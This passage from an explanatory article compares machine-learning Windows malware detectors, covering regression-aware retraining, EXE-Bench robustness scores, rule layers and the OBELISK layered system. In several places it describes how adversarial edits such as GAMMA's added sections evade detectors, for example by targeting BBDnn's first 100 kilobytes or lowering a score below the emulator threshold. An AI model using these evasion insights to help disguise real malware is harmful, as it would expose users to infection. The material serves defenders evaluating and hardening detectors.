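Suppose the old model gives an edited malicious file a score of 3 and correctly flags it, while the source model gives it a score of 1. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.4, a new score of 1 makes the second term 0 and the third 0.4 × ½ × 2² = 0.8. A new score of 2 lowers their sum to 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45. Training therefore raises the score towards the old model's, which makes a lost detection less likely. If the old model had missed the file, the third term would be zero.

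Angioni and colleagues report that their method reduces both kinds of negative flip better than the alternatives they tried. They also prove that a model trained under a limit on regression still converges to the best model that meets the limit as the training data grows. The proof requires the training data to be independent of the old model, so it doesn't apply when a defender reuses the old detector's training set.

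Their experiments don't cover malware. Gradient attacks could supply the altered files for a network such as MalConv, but not for decision trees. A defender with a tree-based detector could use harvested files instead and apply the third term to every training file that the old detector caught. The term discourages lost detections but, unlike EXE-scanner, doesn't rule them out, so the defender still has to count them after retraining.

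### Which static detector to start from

The choice of detector may matter as much as the decision to retrain. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte and colleagues trained 30 static detectors on the same data and attacked them with genetic searches limited to 500 queries per file. The attacks rewrote the DOS header, inserted content before the first section, or used GAMMA to add benign sections.

The robustness score is the area under a curve that plots how many edited files a detector still catches against the number of bytes changed. The score is scaled so that 1 is best. The table shows four of the detectors. Its middle columns give F1 scores on files from the training period and on files from 2019 to 2022.

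| Detector | F1, training period | F1, later files | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees on EMBER features | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| BBDnn, a network that reads the first 100 kilobytes | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| ResNet18, which treats the file as an image | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 |

MalConv matches the trees on ordinary files from the training period but is far easier to evade. BBDnn's score may overstate its robustness, because it reads only the first 100 kilobytes of a file and much of the content that GAMMA adds falls beyond that point. An attacker who knew this could concentrate on the part BBDnn reads.

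A score of 0.80 averages over small and large edits and includes files that the search made against other detectors, so it does not mean that 20% of files evade the trees. When Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues gave GAMMA 500 queries and a weak size penalty, EMBER's trees caught only 14% of the files. *EXE-Bench* also uses only unpacked malware from the training period, which its developers say favours the detectors.

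The benchmark includes no detectors retrained on evasive files. Ponte and colleagues left them out because the fastest published method took 5.7 days for three passes over fewer than 300,000 files, and their own training set is about twice as large. This objection applies mainly to neural networks. The team's tree models trained in four minutes once the features were ready, so searching for evasive files would take most of the time needed to retrain them.

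### The static detector inside a product

Antivirus products usually apply several checks, starting with those that need the least computation. Handwritten rules detect known byte patterns, a static model scores the files that match no rule, and behavioural analysis runs the files that remain uncertain. A retrained static model therefore scores only some of the files, and other components can detect malware that it misses.

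Rules can also cause more false alarms than the model. For *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) collected about 2,700 public rules. The rules caught 24% of malware from the training period and 34% of later malware, but they also flagged about 0.9% of benign files, including legitimate Python installers. At that rate, the vendor in the earlier example would get nearly 9,000 false alarms a day, and changing the model's threshold could not remove them.

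The same rules made GAMMA's attack harder. Most malware that matched a rule before editing still matched it afterwards, because GAMMA adds content without removing any. Some of the added benign content also triggered a rule. One rule exempts a particular legitimate program, but the exemption no longer applied when GAMMA copied fragments of that program into malware. Attacks with 30 or 50 added sections therefore sometimes evaded the whole system less often than attacks with 20.

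Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) tested all three layers together in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*. Their system, OBELISK, combines rules, boosted trees and a neural network that reads reports from an emulator, a program that imitates Windows. They discarded every rule that flagged a benign training file, which left 236. Those rules correctly classified about 13% of the test files with almost no false alarms.

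In the standard version of OBELISK, every file that the first two layers don't flag goes to the emulator, which takes about 8.1 seconds per file. Since nearly all files are benign, a million files a day would keep more than 90 machines busy if each handled one file at a time. The faster versions use two thresholds, δ and 1 − δ. The trees clear a file if its score is at most δ, block it if the score is at least 1 − δ, and send the rest to the emulator. A file that scores 0.03 passes immediately when δ = 0.037 but goes to the emulator when δ = 0.003.

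The fastest version to train, with δ = 0.037, caught about 96% of unedited malware at a false positive rate of about 1%, but it was weak against edited files. An attacker only had to lower the trees' score to 0.037 to avoid the emulator. The behavioural network in this version had also trained on 3,373 reports instead of 67,611, and it stopped almost none of the edited files that reached it. The slow standard version was the most robust in nearly all tests.

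In the standard version, the rules stopped about 75% of the attacks when the attacker didn't know them and about 25% when the attacker did. Products often store their rules on the customer's computer, where an attacker can extract them, so a defender shouldn't count on the higher figure.

These results are probably optimistic. Ponte and colleagues made the evasive files by attacking the first layers or a substitute model, then tested them on the whole system. Searching against the whole system would have taken too long, because each query would have had to wait for the emulator. They also did not try to disguise the files' behaviour.

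A defender who retrains the static model in such a product also has to check how many files it sends to the emulator. If retraining raises the share of uncertain files from 2% to 4%, a product that scans a million files a day will run the emulator 40,000 times instead of 20,000, even if false alarms stay the same. The search used for harvesting should also continue until an edited file's score falls to δ, because a file that scores just below the usual threshold would still go to the emulator.
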